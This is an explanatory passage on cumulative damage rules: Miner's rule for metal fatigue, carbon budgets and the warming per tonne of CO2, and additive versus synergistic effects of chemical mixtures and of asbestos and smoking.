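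Zhang and Maddox then ran their own tests on two types of welded steel joint. Every specimen of a given type received the same mixture of stress ranges, in a random order that repeated until the specimen broke. The tests used three kinds of loading, which differed only in the tension level of the cycles. In fixed-peak loading, all cycles rose to the same maximum tension, so larger cycles dropped further below it. In fixed-trough loading, all cycles started from the same minimum, so larger cycles rose higher. In fixed-average loading, all cycles were centred on the same tension. Miner's rule predicts the same life in all three cases.

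| Loading | Weaker joint: blocks survived | Weaker joint: sum at failure | Stronger joint: sum at failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed peak | 218 | 0.41 | 0.46 and 0.63 |
| Fixed average | 394 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Fixed trough | 2,152 | 4.08 | 1.59 |

The weaker joint lasted ten times as long under fixed-trough loading as under fixed-peak loading. Higher average tension may explain part of that gap, since it shortened this joint's life even when all the cycles were the same size. But it made little difference to the stronger joint in such tests, and that joint's results fell in the same order. The fixed-peak result is especially strong evidence against simple addition because each cycle had the same maximum and minimum stress as the corresponding cycle in the tests used to measure N. The only difference was that cycles of different sizes were mixed together, yet the joints failed at less than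 two-thirds of the predicted life.

Most of these figures come from one specimen each, and two identical tests of the stronger joint gave 0.46 and 0.63. Scatter that large could obscure the difference between fixed-peak and fixed-average loading, but not a tenfold difference in life.

### Why an overload can lengthen life

A large pull on a cracked part stretches the metal just ahead of the crack. When the load falls, the surrounding metal squeezes the stretched region and holds the crack partly shut. The large pull does some damage itself, but smaller cycles after it have to overcome this squeeze before they can open the crack, so they lengthen it less than they otherwise would.

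Unusually deep unloading, called an underload, can have the opposite effect, though the mechanism is less well understood. Zhang and Maddox cite earlier experiments in which underloads made cracks grow up to 1.79 times as fast as expected from simple addition. In their own tests, large cycles acted as underloads when the peak load was fixed and as overloads when the trough was fixed. On average, cracks in the stronger joint grew nearly twice as fast as expected from constant-load tests under fixed-peak loading, and about a quarter more slowly than expected under fixed-trough loading. These differences closely match the errors in Miner's sum, which suggests that the errors arose while the cracks were growing rather than before they formed.

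High loads applied first can therefore make later low loads more damaging, by starting or enlarging a crack, or less damaging, by leaving the crack partly shut.

Overloads also show a limit of the mathematical argument for Miner's rule, which describes a part's state with one number, D. Two parts can have cracks of the same length but different stresses at the crack tip, so the next cycle will damage them by different amounts. To predict that damage, engineers need to know the earlier loads as well as the crack length.

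### Cycles too small to count

Many steels have a *fatigue limit*, a stress range below which cycles of constant size seem never to break them. Engineers often set it at the range that a part survives for 10 million cycles. If N, the number of cycles to failure, is infinite below the limit, each such cycle adds 1/N = 0 to Miner's sum, however many the part undergoes.

The limit applies to a part that has only undergone small cycles. As Calderon-Uriszar-Aldaca and Biezma explain, a crack below a certain length will not grow under a small load. Larger loads can lengthen the crack past that point, and small cycles that were harmless when the part was new then damage it.

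Zhang and Maddox tested this by adding smaller and smaller cycles to fixed-peak loading on the weaker joint, whose fatigue limit was about 31 newtons per square millimetre (N/mm²). Without cycles below the limit, the joint lasted 275 blocks. Adding cycles of 21 N/mm² reduced this to 218, adding cycles of 12.6 reduced it to 212, and adding cycles of 8.4 reduced it to 181. If the small cycles had been harmless, the joint would have lasted about 275 blocks each time.

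In the last of these tests, about 98% of cycles were below the limit. When Zhang and Maddox extended the S-N curve below the limit as a straight line on logarithmic scales, instead of cutting it off there, those cycles accounted for about 43% of Miner's sum. They concluded that even cycles at 27% of the limit did all the damage that the extended curve predicted. That conclusion rests on one specimen at each step, but the steady fall in life is good evidence that cycles below the limit matter. In the stronger joint, cycles at 70% of the limit did their full predicted damage, but cycles at 46% did not.

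As a compromise, some design standards extend the curve at a shallower angle, so that small cycles count as doing some damage, but less than the straight extension implies. According to the 2021 review, both extensions tend to overestimate fatigue life in most tests with varying loads.

### The search for a better rule

Researchers have proposed many replacements for Miner's rule. Meggiolaro and colleagues cite a 1998 survey that listed 56 rules for adding up fatigue damage, but according to the 2021 review, no nonlinear rule has found wide acceptance. One reason is that some alternatives that are more accurate require substantially more test data, as *A non-linear damage accumulation fatigue model for predicting strain life* (2012) reports. A rule that depends on the order of the loads also needs a forecast of that order, and nobody has one for the waves that will strike an oil platform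 over the next 30 years.

A method that is accurate in one set of tests may not be accurate in another. Manson and Halford's two-phase method is a strong alternative to Miner's rule because it needs the same inputs. In their own comparison, it overestimated life by 12% on average, against 37% for Miner's rule. But the 2021 review also describes tests in which stainless steel was pulled and pushed and then twisted, or twisted first, and both methods overestimated its life.

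Manson and Halford added a second term to one of their own formulas after deciding that the steep early losses it predicted were probably unrealistic. For a part that would last 1,000 cycles at a high load and 100,000 at a lower one, the original formula implied that spending 1% of the part's life at the high load would use up nearly half of its life at the lower one.

Meggiolaro and colleagues conclude that nonlinear rules are generally "not robust" and that Miner's rule remains the best choice for parts under combined pulling and twisting. In their own tests, the rule's prediction of 285 blocks for one combination of loading patterns was within about 1% of the result, but its prediction for another was off by about 50%.

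### Margins, diagrams and inspections

Engineers who still use Miner's sum can set the limit below 1. Zhang and Maddox recommend a limit of 0.4 for welded joints under loading similar to their fixed-peak tests. Offshore design codes do the same with a *design fatigue factor*, which multiplies the service life used in the calculation. With a factor of 10, a joint meant to last 20 years must have a calculated life of at least 200 years, so its sum after 20 years cannot exceed 0.1. Codes reserve the largest factors for joints that inspectors cannot reach and whose failure would be serious.

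Calderon-Uriszar-Aldaca and Biezma propose calculating the margin by finding the most damaging order in which the loads could arrive, then multiplying Miner's sum by a factor large enough to cover it. In the earlier example with exponents of 1 and 3, the worst order is high cycles until the damage reaches 0.19, then low cycles until failure at a sum of 0.615. A limit of 0.61 is therefore safe for any mixture of the two loads. With the most favourable order, however, the part would last until the sum reached 1.385, so the same limit would retire it with more than half of its life unused. The margin also covers only the effects in the damage formula, so it would not cover an underload that makes later cycles more damaging.

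A single margin is less useful when two kinds of damage make each other worse. Metal under steady load at high temperature slowly deforms and weakens, a process called *creep*. Engineers can add up creep damage as t/T, the time spent at each stress and temperature divided by the time to failure under those conditions. But limiting the sum of the creep and fatigue totals to 1 can be unsafe, because each can speed up the other.

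Designers instead plot the two totals on a *creep-fatigue interaction diagram* and require the point to stay inside a boundary that bends towards the origin. In the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' diagram for two common stainless steels, 304 and 316, the boundary is two straight lines, one from full fatigue life with no creep and the other from full creep life with no fatigue, which meet at 0.3 of each. A part that has used 0.3 of its fatigue life may therefore use only 0.3 of its creep life, whereas simple addition would allow 0.7. Each total is still a linear sum, and the diagram corrects only for the interaction between fatigue and creep.

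Engineers can also check the part itself. In *damage-tolerant* design, common in aircraft, they assume that a crack is already present and calculate how long it would take to grow from the smallest size inspectors can reliably detect to a dangerous size. They schedule inspections often enough to have more than one chance of finding it. If the growth would take 10,000 flights, for example, they might inspect the part every 5,000.

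Crack-growth calculations can go wrong for the same reasons as Miner's sum. If cracks grew twice as fast as predicted, as they nearly did in the fixed-peak tests, the 10,000 flights would shrink to 5,000 and inspectors might have only one chance to find the crack. But each inspection replaces part of the prediction with a measurement, so an error in the growth rate builds up only until the next inspection, rather than over the whole life of the part.

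## Why does warming follow total carbon emissions, and when does it stop?

Carbon budgets are based on the transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions (TCRE), which is the rise in average global temperature divided by total CO2 emissions. Jones, Friedlingstein and colleagues (2025), in *TCRE and ZEC Assessment Workshop*, recommend measuring it in model runs where only CO2 changes, when total emissions are at or near 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon.

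The latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, was published in 2021. Its central estimate is about 1.6 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon emitted, according to Avakumović's *Carbon Budget Concept and its Deviation Through the Pulse Response Lens*. The IPCC's likely range is 1.0 to 2.3 °C. A tonne of carbon forms 3.67 tonnes of CO2, so the central estimate is about 0.44 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C.

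### Calculating the remaining budget

The simplest version of the calculation is

remaining budget = (temperature limit − warming so far − allowance for other causes) / TCRE.

Human activities had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C in 2025, according to Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026). A limit of 1.5 °C therefore leaves 0.13 °C of further warming. If CO2 caused all of it, people could emit about 300 billion more tonnes.

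But other pollutants affect the temperature too. Methane and nitrous oxide warm the planet, while sulphur pollution from burning coal and oil cools it, so cleaning up that pollution adds warming. After allowing for these effects, Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* puts the budget for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C at 130 billion tonnes of CO2. The IGCC, the research project that produces the estimate, counts from the start of 2026. At the central TCRE, 130 billion tonnes would cause about 0.06 °C of warming, so the other 0.07 °C must cover other pollutants and smaller adjustments. This is only a rough inference, because the full calculation uses ranges rather than single values.

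For an 83% chance of staying below 1.5 °C, the budget is 30 billion tonnes, less than a year's emissions. The central estimate stayed at 130 billion tonnes for a second year, although people had emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between. According to Climate Change Tracker, human-caused warming had risen less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. The budget is therefore a repeated estimate of how much more people can emit, and it doesn't necessarily fall by the amount they have emitted since the last one.

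In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* put the remaining budget slightly higher, at 150 billion tonnes. It projected emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for the year. At that rate, the budget would run out in about three and a half years. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes all of the year's increase to changes in land use. Emissions from these changes are harder to estimate than those from fossil fuels, so the amount already emitted is uncertain too.

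Budgets for higher warming limits show that the relationship is nearly linear. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) lists budgets of 170, 525 and 1,055 billion tonnes for 1.5, 1.7 and 2 °C. Raising the limit from 1.5 to 1.7 °C adds 355 billion tonnes, and raising it from 1.7 to 2 °C adds 530 billion. Both work out at about 0.56 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. This rate is higher than the TCRE alone, probably because other pollutants cause part of the warming in each step.

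### Why the line is nearly straight

Each extra tonne of CO2 in the air traps less heat than the one before. The heat trapped rises with the logarithm of the concentration, so each doubling adds the same amount. The Global Carbon Project expects the concentration to reach 427.7 parts per million (ppm) in 2026, 54% above its pre-industrial level. One more ppm therefore traps about 65% as much extra heat as it would have before industrialisation.

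If nothing else changed, warming would level off as emissions grew. But the ocean and land absorb a smaller share of each new tonne as carbon builds up in them, so more of it stays in the air. The ocean also becomes less effective at drawing heat away from the surface. These changes roughly offset the logarithm, so warming plotted against total emissions is close to a straight line. Seshadri regards this cancellation as something that happens to occur on Earth, with no deeper explanation.

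The cancellation no longer holds when total emissions are very high. Herrington and Zickfeld (2014), in *Path independence of climate and carbon cycle response*, ran a simplified Earth system model through 24 emissions scenarios, with totals from 1,275 to 5,275 billion tonnes of carbon. Warming per tonne was constant up to about 1,500 billion tonnes and then declined. The usual budget for 2 °C, counted from the start of industrialisation, is about 1,200 billion tonnes, which is within the range where warming per tonne is constant.

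A carbon budget would still work if the line relating warming to total emissions curved, because the budget requires only that warming depend on how much carbon is emitted in total, not on when. But if the real line flattens, assuming a straight one makes the budget too small. Avakumović reports that other researchers have criticized the IPCC's method for this.

### Why the schedule hardly matters

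Path independence has a different cause. MacDougall tested path independence by running a climate model with CO2 rising at different steady rates. In one set of runs, the ocean and land absorbed carbon as usual. In the other set, the CO2 that warmed the planet was cut off from the carbon cycle, so all of it stayed in the air.

Raising the rate from 2 to 5 ppm a year increased the budget for 2 °C by 17% with the carbon cycle disconnected, but changed it by only 0.3% with the carbon cycle connected. Carbon uptake must therefore remove most of the rate's effect on the budget.

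When CO2 rises quickly, two effects on the warming per tonne nearly cancel. The ocean has less time to absorb carbon, so it takes fewer emissions to reach a given concentration, which increases the warming per tonne. But the ocean also has less time to warm up, so it draws heat from the surface more efficiently, which reduces the warming per tonne.

MacDougall's simple model of the ocean shows why the cancellation covers a wide range of rates. With b as the yearly rise in CO2, warming per tonne at a fixed concentration has the form

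K / (A + p/√b + q√b),

where K, A, p and q are constants. The term p/√b is for carbon uptake, and q√b is for heat uptake. Suppose both terms equal 1 at the current rate. Doubling the rate changes them to 0.71 and 1.41, so their sum rises only from 2 to 2.12, or 6%. The warming per tonne changes by even less, because A stays the same. If only the heat term varied, it would rise by 41% with nothing to offset it.

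The cancellation is exact when the two terms are equal. In physical terms, that happens when two ratios match:

carbon left in the air / carbon absorbed by the ocean = extra heat escaping to space / extra heat absorbed by the ocean.

MacDougall estimates from observations that the carbon ratio is 1.5 and the heat ratio is 2.5. In the model, those values are close enough that warming depends little on when the carbon is emitted. But the heat ratio is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.45 to 10, so the observations cannot rule out that timing matters more.

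MacDougall finds no fundamental reason for the two ratios to be so close and calls the match "a coincidence unique to CO2". About 99% of the methane in the air and ocean is in the air, so its air-to-ocean ratio is far too high to match the heat ratio. For nitrous oxide, the share in the air is about 80%. The same cancellation does not occur for these gases, which is one reason they need a separate allowance in the budget.

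Seshadri argues that warming from CO2 is path independent for the same reason as warming from HFC-143a, which is that total emissions change much faster than the share still in the air. This explanation requires a large difference in speed rather than a close match between two ratios. But both explanations imply that path independence should weaken when emissions become very slow, as they would near the end of a transition away from fossil fuels.

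### After emissions stop

The *zero emissions commitment* is the change in global temperature after CO2 emissions stop. This change would be zero if temperature depended only on total emissions. But the ocean and land keep absorbing CO2, which cools the planet. The ocean also takes up less heat as it approaches balance with the warmer surface, which lets the surface warm further.

The result is a small difference between two large effects, so models differ even on its sign. Avakumović reports a comparison in which the temperature change 50 years after emissions stopped ranged from −0.36 to +0.29 °C. At the central TCRE estimate, 0.29 °C corresponds to about 660 billion tonnes of CO2, more than four times the remaining budget for 1.5 °C.

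The commitment also depends on how warm the planet is when emissions stop. In a NASA model, the later cooling was greater when warming was higher, but other models do not show this pattern. Jones and colleagues therefore treat the commitment as a correction to the budget rather than a fixed property of the climate. They recommend reporting the time and the total emissions with each estimate.

This makes reaching 1.5 °C different from staying there. *AERA-MIP*, presented by Silvy and Frölicher (2025), adjusted emissions in several Earth system models over time until the temperature settled at a chosen level. It converted other pollutants into the amount of CO2 with the same heating effect. At 1.5 °C, emissions after 2100 could still average the equivalent of 1 billion tonnes of carbon a year, because the warming per tonne fell while the temperature held steady.

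By 2150, the average budget for emissions after 2025 was 2.2 times the first estimate, but results from individual models ranged from −0.8 to 6.9 times. A negative budget means that people would have to remove more CO2 than they emitted over the period. The size of the budget therefore depends on how long people want to keep the temperature at the limit, which the total does not show.

### Removals, thawing soil and tipping points

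If people exceed the budget, they could try to remove CO2 from the air later. Suppose they emit 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, which warms the planet by 1.6 °C, and then remove 500 billion. If removals exactly reversed the effect of emissions, the planet would cool by 0.8 °C. But if the earlier emissions caused another 0.1 °C of delayed warming, it would cool by only 0.7 °C. If they caused delayed cooling instead, the removals would look more effective than expected.

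Jones and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate the response to removals, combining the TCRE with the zero emissions commitment. They say there is less evidence on removals than on emissions. For now, the asymmetry between emissions and removals has little effect on the running total. The Global Carbon Project calculates that removal methods, excluding forest planting and similar measures, offset less than 30 minutes of the year's fossil emissions. The asymmetry would matter much more in plans that exceed the budget by hundreds of billions of tonnes and rely on removals to return to it.

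Warming can also release carbon that people did not emit directly. Permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year, holds plant remains that rot when it thaws. If each degree of warming released 50 billion tonnes of CO2 from permafrost, then at the central TCRE, every 1,000 billion tonnes that people emitted would release about 22 billion more. A budget could account for this by using a slightly higher TCRE.

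A *tipping point* is harder to allow for. It is a level of change beyond which part of the climate system shifts into a different state, often because the change sustains itself. If a large forest died off above 2 °C, the tonne that pushed the temperature past that threshold would do far more harm than the one before. If scientists knew the threshold, they could still set a budget that kept the temperature below it. But if the forest did not recover when the temperature fell again, a budget that allowed a temporary overshoot would not account for the damage.

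Some parts of the climate also respond to the speed of emissions. Herrington and Zickfeld found that Arctic sea ice followed total emissions closely, but the largest response of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north, depended strongly on how fast emissions occurred. A limit on the total alone would therefore not fully protect the circulation.

### Equal totals, unequal warming

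The climate models behind the TCRE may understate path dependence if they leave out slow changes on land. In *Carbon system state determines warming potential of emissions*, Winkler, Myneni and colleagues (2024) tested this with a model in which forests can spread, compete and burn. Every run emitted 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon, over 100 or 200 years. Emissions were constant, grew exponentially, rose and then fell, or started high and declined steadily to zero.

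| Schedule | Warming over 100 years | Warming over 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.85 °C | 1.78 °C |
| Exponential growth | 1.86 °C | 1.82 °C |
| Rise and fall | 1.94 °C | 1.72 °C |
| Steady decline | 1.89 °C | 1.63 °C |

The widest gap, 0.31 °C, was between a 100-year rise and fall and a 200-year steady decline, so it reflects the schedules' length as well as their shape. Among schedules of the same length, the gap was about 0.2 °C over 200 years and 0.1 °C over 100. The 100-year gap is hard to distinguish from natural variation between runs. Each schedule was run three times, and the standard deviation for the rise and fall alone was 0.15 °C.

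The slow spread of forests plausibly explains the 200-year results. Forests take decades or centuries to expand into areas that warming has made suitable for them, so when most emissions came early, they had more time to grow and absorb carbon before the run ended. When emissions declined steadily, only 30% of the carbon was still in the air at the end, compared with 47% when emissions grew exponentially. The ocean's uptake of heat offset some of this difference, as MacDougall's account would predict, but not all of it.

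In the steady-decline run, the temperature peaked before emissions reached zero. Cumulative emissions were still rising while the planet cooled, so a higher total did not always mean more warming. Temperature differences between schedules shrank after emissions stopped, but some schedules still differed by up to 0.2 °C a century later.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that warming depends on how much carbon the land and ocean have already absorbed, as well as on the total emitted. They think this adds uncertainty to the TCRE (the warming per unit of carbon emitted) but doesn't fundamentally invalidate it. They examined only one Earth system model in detail, and a different treatment of forests could make the effect larger or smaller.

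### Are the corrections small enough?

Defenders of the carbon budget can reply that the schedule of emissions matters little compared with the total. Avakumović searched for the schedules that would produce the most and least warming in a given year for the same total emissions. Even these extremes changed the temperature by less than 10% of the total warming, and the difference faded over time. The search covered far more schedules than Winkler and colleagues considered, but it used a simple climate model that does not represent forests separately.

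The uncertainty in the TCRE itself is also much larger. The IPCC's likely range extends about 40% above and below the central estimate. For working out how much CO2 people can emit, a better estimate of the average warming per tonne would usually be more useful than a forecast of the exact emissions schedule. Scientists can also subtract an allowance for warming after emissions stop, as they do for methane.

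This reply is stronger for 2 °C than for 1.5 °C. At the central TCRE, a correction of 0.1 °C equals about 230 billion tonnes of CO2. That is roughly a fifth of the 1,055 billion tonnes that the 2025 Global Carbon Budget gives for 2 °C, but more than the entire remaining budget for 1.5 °C. As a budget runs out, the same error becomes a larger share of what is left, so the total is least useful for deciding exactly when to stop emitting.

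### From degrees to damage

Even a perfect carbon budget would predict temperature rather than harm. Economists often assume that damage rises faster than temperature. If it rises with the square of warming, for example, going from 1 to 1.1 °C adds 0.21 units of damage, while going from 2 to 2.1 °C adds 0.41. Both steps take 230 billion tonnes of emissions, but the second does almost twice as much damage.

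This matters when people use the budget to divide responsibility. Suppose two groups of countries each cause 1 °C of warming, and damage grows with the square of warming. Each group accounts for half the temperature rise. Either group alone would do 1 unit of harm, but together they do 4, so assigning each group only the harm it would do alone leaves half the damage unassigned. If one group emits first and each is assigned the harm it adds at the time, the first is responsible for 1 unit and the second for 3.

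Damage depends on how fast the planet warms and how long it stays warm, as well as on the temperature it reaches, so a limit on total emissions may not cap the damage. People have less time to adapt to rapid warming, and the sea can go on rising after temperatures stabilise. Winkler and colleagues found that emitting carbon earlier might lead to less surface warming, ocean acidification and loss of sea ice, but more sea level rise as the water warms and expands. An emissions schedule that is better for farmers in a hot region could therefore be worse for people on a low-lying coast, even with the same total emissions.

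## When do different hazards do more harm together than apart?

Radiation and carbon budgets each cover a single hazard, but people and wildlife often face several at once, such as a dozen pesticides in the same river. To judge whether these hazards interact, toxicologists use the two rules in ATSDR's framework, dose additivity (also called dose addition) and response additivity (also called independent action).

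### Two rules for one mixture

*Dose addition*, which Loewe and Muischnek proposed in 1926, treats each chemical as a stronger or weaker version of the others. Suppose that a concentration E₁ of one chemical kills half the animals in a test, and a concentration E₂ of another does the same. A mixture with concentrations c₁ and c₂ should then kill half of them when

c₁/E₁ + c₂/E₂ = 1.

The formula has the same form as Miner's sum, and it works for other levels of harm too, as long as every E refers to the same level.

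*Independent action*, which Bliss proposed in 1939, treats each chemical as a separate chance of death. An animal survives the mixture only if it survives every component, so the chances of survival multiply. If the chemicals alone kill with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the mixture kills with probability

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

*Quantifying Synergy* (Cedergreen, 2014) explains that dose addition assumes the chemicals in a mixture act on the same biological target, while independent action assumes they act on different targets. Both assume that no chemical changes the toxicity of another.

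Suppose two chemicals each kill a share c²/(1 + c²) of the animals, where c is the concentration divided by the concentration that kills half of them. At c = 0.5, either chemical alone kills 20%. If a mixture contains both at c = 0.5, dose addition treats it as a single chemical at c = 1 and predicts 50% deaths. Independent action predicts 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. If 43% of the animals die, the chemicals are synergistic under independent action but antagonistic under dose addition.

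One argument for dose addition is that it is correct when the two chemicals are the same substance from different bottles. The two half doses then make one full dose, which kills 50%, whereas independent action would imply that the substance is synergistic with itself. But dose addition can also predict less harm than independent action. If the curve is √c/(1 + √c), which rises quickly and then flattens, each half dose kills 41%. Dose addition still predicts 50%, while independent action predicts 66%. The two rules agree if the curve is 1 − e^(−kc), because multiplying the chances of survival is then the same as adding the doses.

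The confusion between joint effects and synergy that ATSDR warns about came up in a dispute over a frog study. Hayes and colleagues exposed tadpoles to nine pesticides, each at 0.1 parts per billion, and found that the mixture affected the tadpoles' development much more than any single pesticide did. LeBlanc and Wang (2006), in *Chemical Mixtures*, objected that the experiment could not rule out either kind of additivity. Hayes (2006), in a reply also called *Chemical Mixtures*, agreed but pointed out that the original article never used the word "synergy".

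### From dose addition to a hazard index

Regulators can turn dose addition into a cumulative budget by dividing each exposure by the limit for that chemical. The total is the *hazard index*:

hazard index = x₁/L₁ + x₂/L₂ + x₃/L₃ + …,

where x is the exposure and L the limit. Three chemicals at 40%, 30% and 50% of their limits have a hazard index of 1.2. Each is within its own limit, but together they exceed the budget of 1.

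A hazard index above 1 does not mean that harm will occur, because the limits usually include safety margins. Adding the fractions may also overstate the danger if one chemical damages the liver and another the kidneys, so assessors can calculate a separate index for each organ.

*Including a Mixture Allocation Factor in the REACH Revision is Crucial* (Backhaus, Scholze and colleagues, 2025) describes an older use of dose addition, in which regulators convert dioxin-like chemicals into equivalent amounts of the dioxin TCDD. It compares this to expressing greenhouse gases as CO2 equivalents. A weakness of such conversions is that the right rate can depend on the period of interest, as it does for methane, which decays much faster than CO2.

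### Harm from doses that seem harmless

Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "nothing"*, tested whether chemicals have a combined effect at doses too low for each to have a measurable effect alone. They used yeast cells that respond to the hormone oestrogen, and eight chemicals that weakly imitate it, including bisphenol A, an ingredient in some plastics. In one test, they mixed all eight, each at half the concentration that alone would produce 1% of the maximum response.

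No single chemical had a measurable effect at that concentration, but the mixture did. Dose addition predicted the mixture's effect closely. Independent action underestimated it, as did *effect summation*, which adds up the separate responses.

The curve c²/(1 + c²) shows how this can happen. The response is 1% at c = 0.1 and 0.25% at half that concentration. Eight responses of 0.25% add up to 2%, but the eight concentrations add up to c = 0.4, where the response is 14%. At the low end of the curve, the response grows faster than the dose, so each chemical adds more when the others are already present.

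The size of this gap depends on the curve's shape. With the shallower curve c/(1 + c), the same calculation gives about 4% under all three methods. Kortenkamp writes in *Endocrine Disruption* that researchers need to combine more chemicals to see an effect when the curves are shallow. The team chose eight because the curves for many of these chemicals fall between the two shapes.

This experiment therefore shows a failure of limits on single substances, not of adding up doses. If each chemical's limit were the concentration that produces a 1% response, all eight would pass at half their limits, but the hazard index would be 8 × 0.5 = 4, well above 1.

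Regulators often base limits on a *no-observed-effect concentration*, the highest tested concentration without a statistically significant effect. A chemical may still have an effect at this concentration that a small or noisy experiment missed. For one form of the pesticide DDT, Kortenkamp's team estimated that the response at this concentration was 9% of the maximum.

Even independent action implies that many small effects can matter. Kortenkamp calculates that 100 chemicals, each with a 1% effect, would have a joint effect of 63%. If each had a 0.1% effect, the joint effect would still be 9.5%. Under independent action, there is no joint effect only if every separate effect is exactly zero, which no experiment can establish.

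In another experiment, Rajapakse, Silva and Kortenkamp mixed 11 weak chemicals with the natural hormone estradiol, using 50,000 parts of the chemicals to one part of the hormone. Each chemical alone had no detectable effect, but together they almost doubled the hormone's effect, again as dose addition predicted.

Yeast cells lack the organs that absorb, break down and excrete chemicals in an animal. When asked about this, Kortenkamp agreed that animals might show synergy that yeast could not. Backhaus and colleagues cite later experiments in which mixtures of phthalates and pesticides caused malformations in animals at doses well below each chemical's no-effect level. These chemicals worked in different ways, so joint effects at low doses don't require a shared mechanism.

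### Asbestos and smoking

Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman (1979) compared lung cancer deaths among asbestos insulation workers with those in a control group of more than 73,000 men from an American Cancer Society study. The workers came from a group of 17,800 in the United States and Canada. *Asbestos-Related Diseases* (1984), a report by an American Medical Association council, reproduces the results:

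| Group | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years | Relative to the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Neither hazard | 11 | 1.0 |
| Asbestos only | 58 | 5.2 |
| Smoking only | 123 | 10.9 |
| Both | 602 | 53.2 |

If the harms add up, each hazard adds its own deaths to the ordinary rate of 11. Asbestos adds 47 and smoking adds 112, so the rate with both should be 11 + 47 + 112 = 170. Independent action predicts almost the same figure, because the product of two small probabilities is tiny. The actual rate was more than three times the additive prediction.

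On a multiplicative scale, each hazard multiplies the rate, so both together should produce 5.2 × 10.9 = 57 times the ordinary rate, close to the 53 that the researchers found. The same data show strong synergy on an additive scale but almost no interaction on a multiplicative one.

A multiplicative result is plausible if cancer requires several steps. Suppose smoking makes one step 10.9 times as frequent and asbestos makes another 5.2 times as frequent. If both steps must occur, the two increases multiply. Even though each hazard acts independently on its own step, a budget that added their separate harms would count only 159 of the 591 extra deaths.

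The multiplicative fit is less certain than it looks. According to Muscat (1995), only 4 of the 276 lung cancer cases among Hammond's insulation workers were in men who had never smoked. The risk for non-smokers was estimated at 5.2 times the ordinary rate, but given chance variation alone, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 13 times. The multiplicative prediction could then be anywhere from 15 to 145 times the ordinary rate, so almost any strong joint effect would fit. But the additive prediction would be no higher than about 23 times, so the data still count against simple addition.

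Later studies generally found weaker interaction. A 2013 study by Markowitz and colleagues compared more than 2,000 insulation workers with more than 50,000 men who had not worked with asbestos. Safety+Health's *Smoking, asbestos exposure ups workers’ lung cancer death risk* reports that asbestos raised the lung cancer death rate 5.2-fold among non-smokers, while asbestos and smoking together raised it more than 28-fold. Smoking alone raised it 10.3-fold in the same study. The combined increase is well above the additive prediction of 14.5-fold but well below the multiplicative prediction of 54-fold.

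The result also depended on whether workers had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually follows heavy exposure. The joint increase was 14.4-fold among workers without asbestosis, close to the additive prediction of 12.9 for that group. Among those with the disease, it was about 37-fold, more than twice the additive prediction. So two hazards may be nearly additive at one level of exposure and synergistic at another.

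In 2015, Ngamwong and colleagues pooled the results of many studies of asbestos, smoking and lung cancer. In studies that followed workers over time, smokers exposed to asbestos had 8.9 times the lung cancer risk of people with neither exposure. An additive model predicts 8.1 times the risk, and a multiplicative model predicts 17.5. In studies that compared lung cancer patients with other people, the figure was 8.7, against predictions of 6.4 and 9.6. The first result is closer to the additive prediction and the second to the multiplicative one, so the evidence does not support a single rule.

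The choice of scale matters for assigning responsibility. In Hammond's data, ending smoking among the asbestos workers would have cut the death rate by 90%, from 602 to 58. Removing the asbestos instead would have cut it by 80%, to 123. The two reductions add up to 170% because many of the deaths required both hazards and so are counted in both reductions.

Harm is harder to track when it appears long after exposure. Selikoff, Hammond and Seidman's *Latency of Asbestos Disease among Insulation Workers* found little increase in cancer deaths during the first 15 to 19 years after men started the work. Lung cancer peaked after about 30 to 35 years. An employer who watched only recent deaths would have seen little reason to limit exposure while most of the damage was accumulating.

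Radon and smoking also do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms. In 2005, Darby and colleagues pooled 13 European studies of radon in homes and estimated the risk of lung cancer by age 75. For a lifelong non-smoker, the risk rises from 0.4% without radon to 0.7% at 400 becquerels per cubic metre, a high level for a home. For a smoker, it rises from 10% to 16%. So that radon level adds about 0.3 percentage points for a non-smoker and 6 for a smoker.

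These estimates assume that radon raises both groups' risk by the same proportion, so they are not independent evidence that the hazards multiply. Darby and colleagues found no significant difference between the two proportions. In a 1999 review of radon risks, a US National Academies committee preferred a rule for miners that falls between adding and multiplying the risks. Under either rule, the same radon limit allows much more risk for smokers.

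### How common is synergy between chemicals?

The answer depends partly on how far a mixture must deviate from additivity to count as synergistic. *Acute and Chronic Toxicity of Binary Mixtures of Bisphenol A* calls a mixture synergistic if its fractions in the dose-addition formula total less than 0.8 when it produces the expected effect. Cedergreen requires a total below 0.5, which means the mixture is at least twice as potent as predicted. A mixture with a total of 0.6 is therefore synergistic by the first definition but additive by Cedergreen's.

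With the twofold cut-off, Cedergreen found the following among mixtures of two chemicals:

| Type of chemical | Synergistic | Within a factor of two of dose addition |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | 7% | 88% |
| Metals | 3% | 86% |
| Antifoulants | 26% | 64% |

Among mixtures of three or four antifoulants (chemicals that stop organisms from growing on ships), 20 out of 33 were synergistic. Cedergreen suggests this is probably because most antifouling products contain several ingredients, and manufacturers choose ones that strengthen each other. A low rate of synergy among ordinary mixtures may therefore be a poor guide to the rate among combinations chosen for their effect.

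About 95% of the synergistic pesticide mixtures contained an azole fungicide or a cholinesterase-inhibiting insecticide. Both types interfere with enzymes that animals use to break down other chemicals, so a second poison can stay in the body longer.

Other combinations do more harm because one chemical helps activate another. Certain insecticides take effect only after an animal's body converts them into a more toxic form, and the weedkiller atrazine can speed up that conversion. In one experiment, atrazine made the insecticide chlorpyrifos about four times as toxic to midge larvae. Regulators who know these mechanisms can look for dangerous pairs among particular groups of chemicals instead of testing every possible combination.

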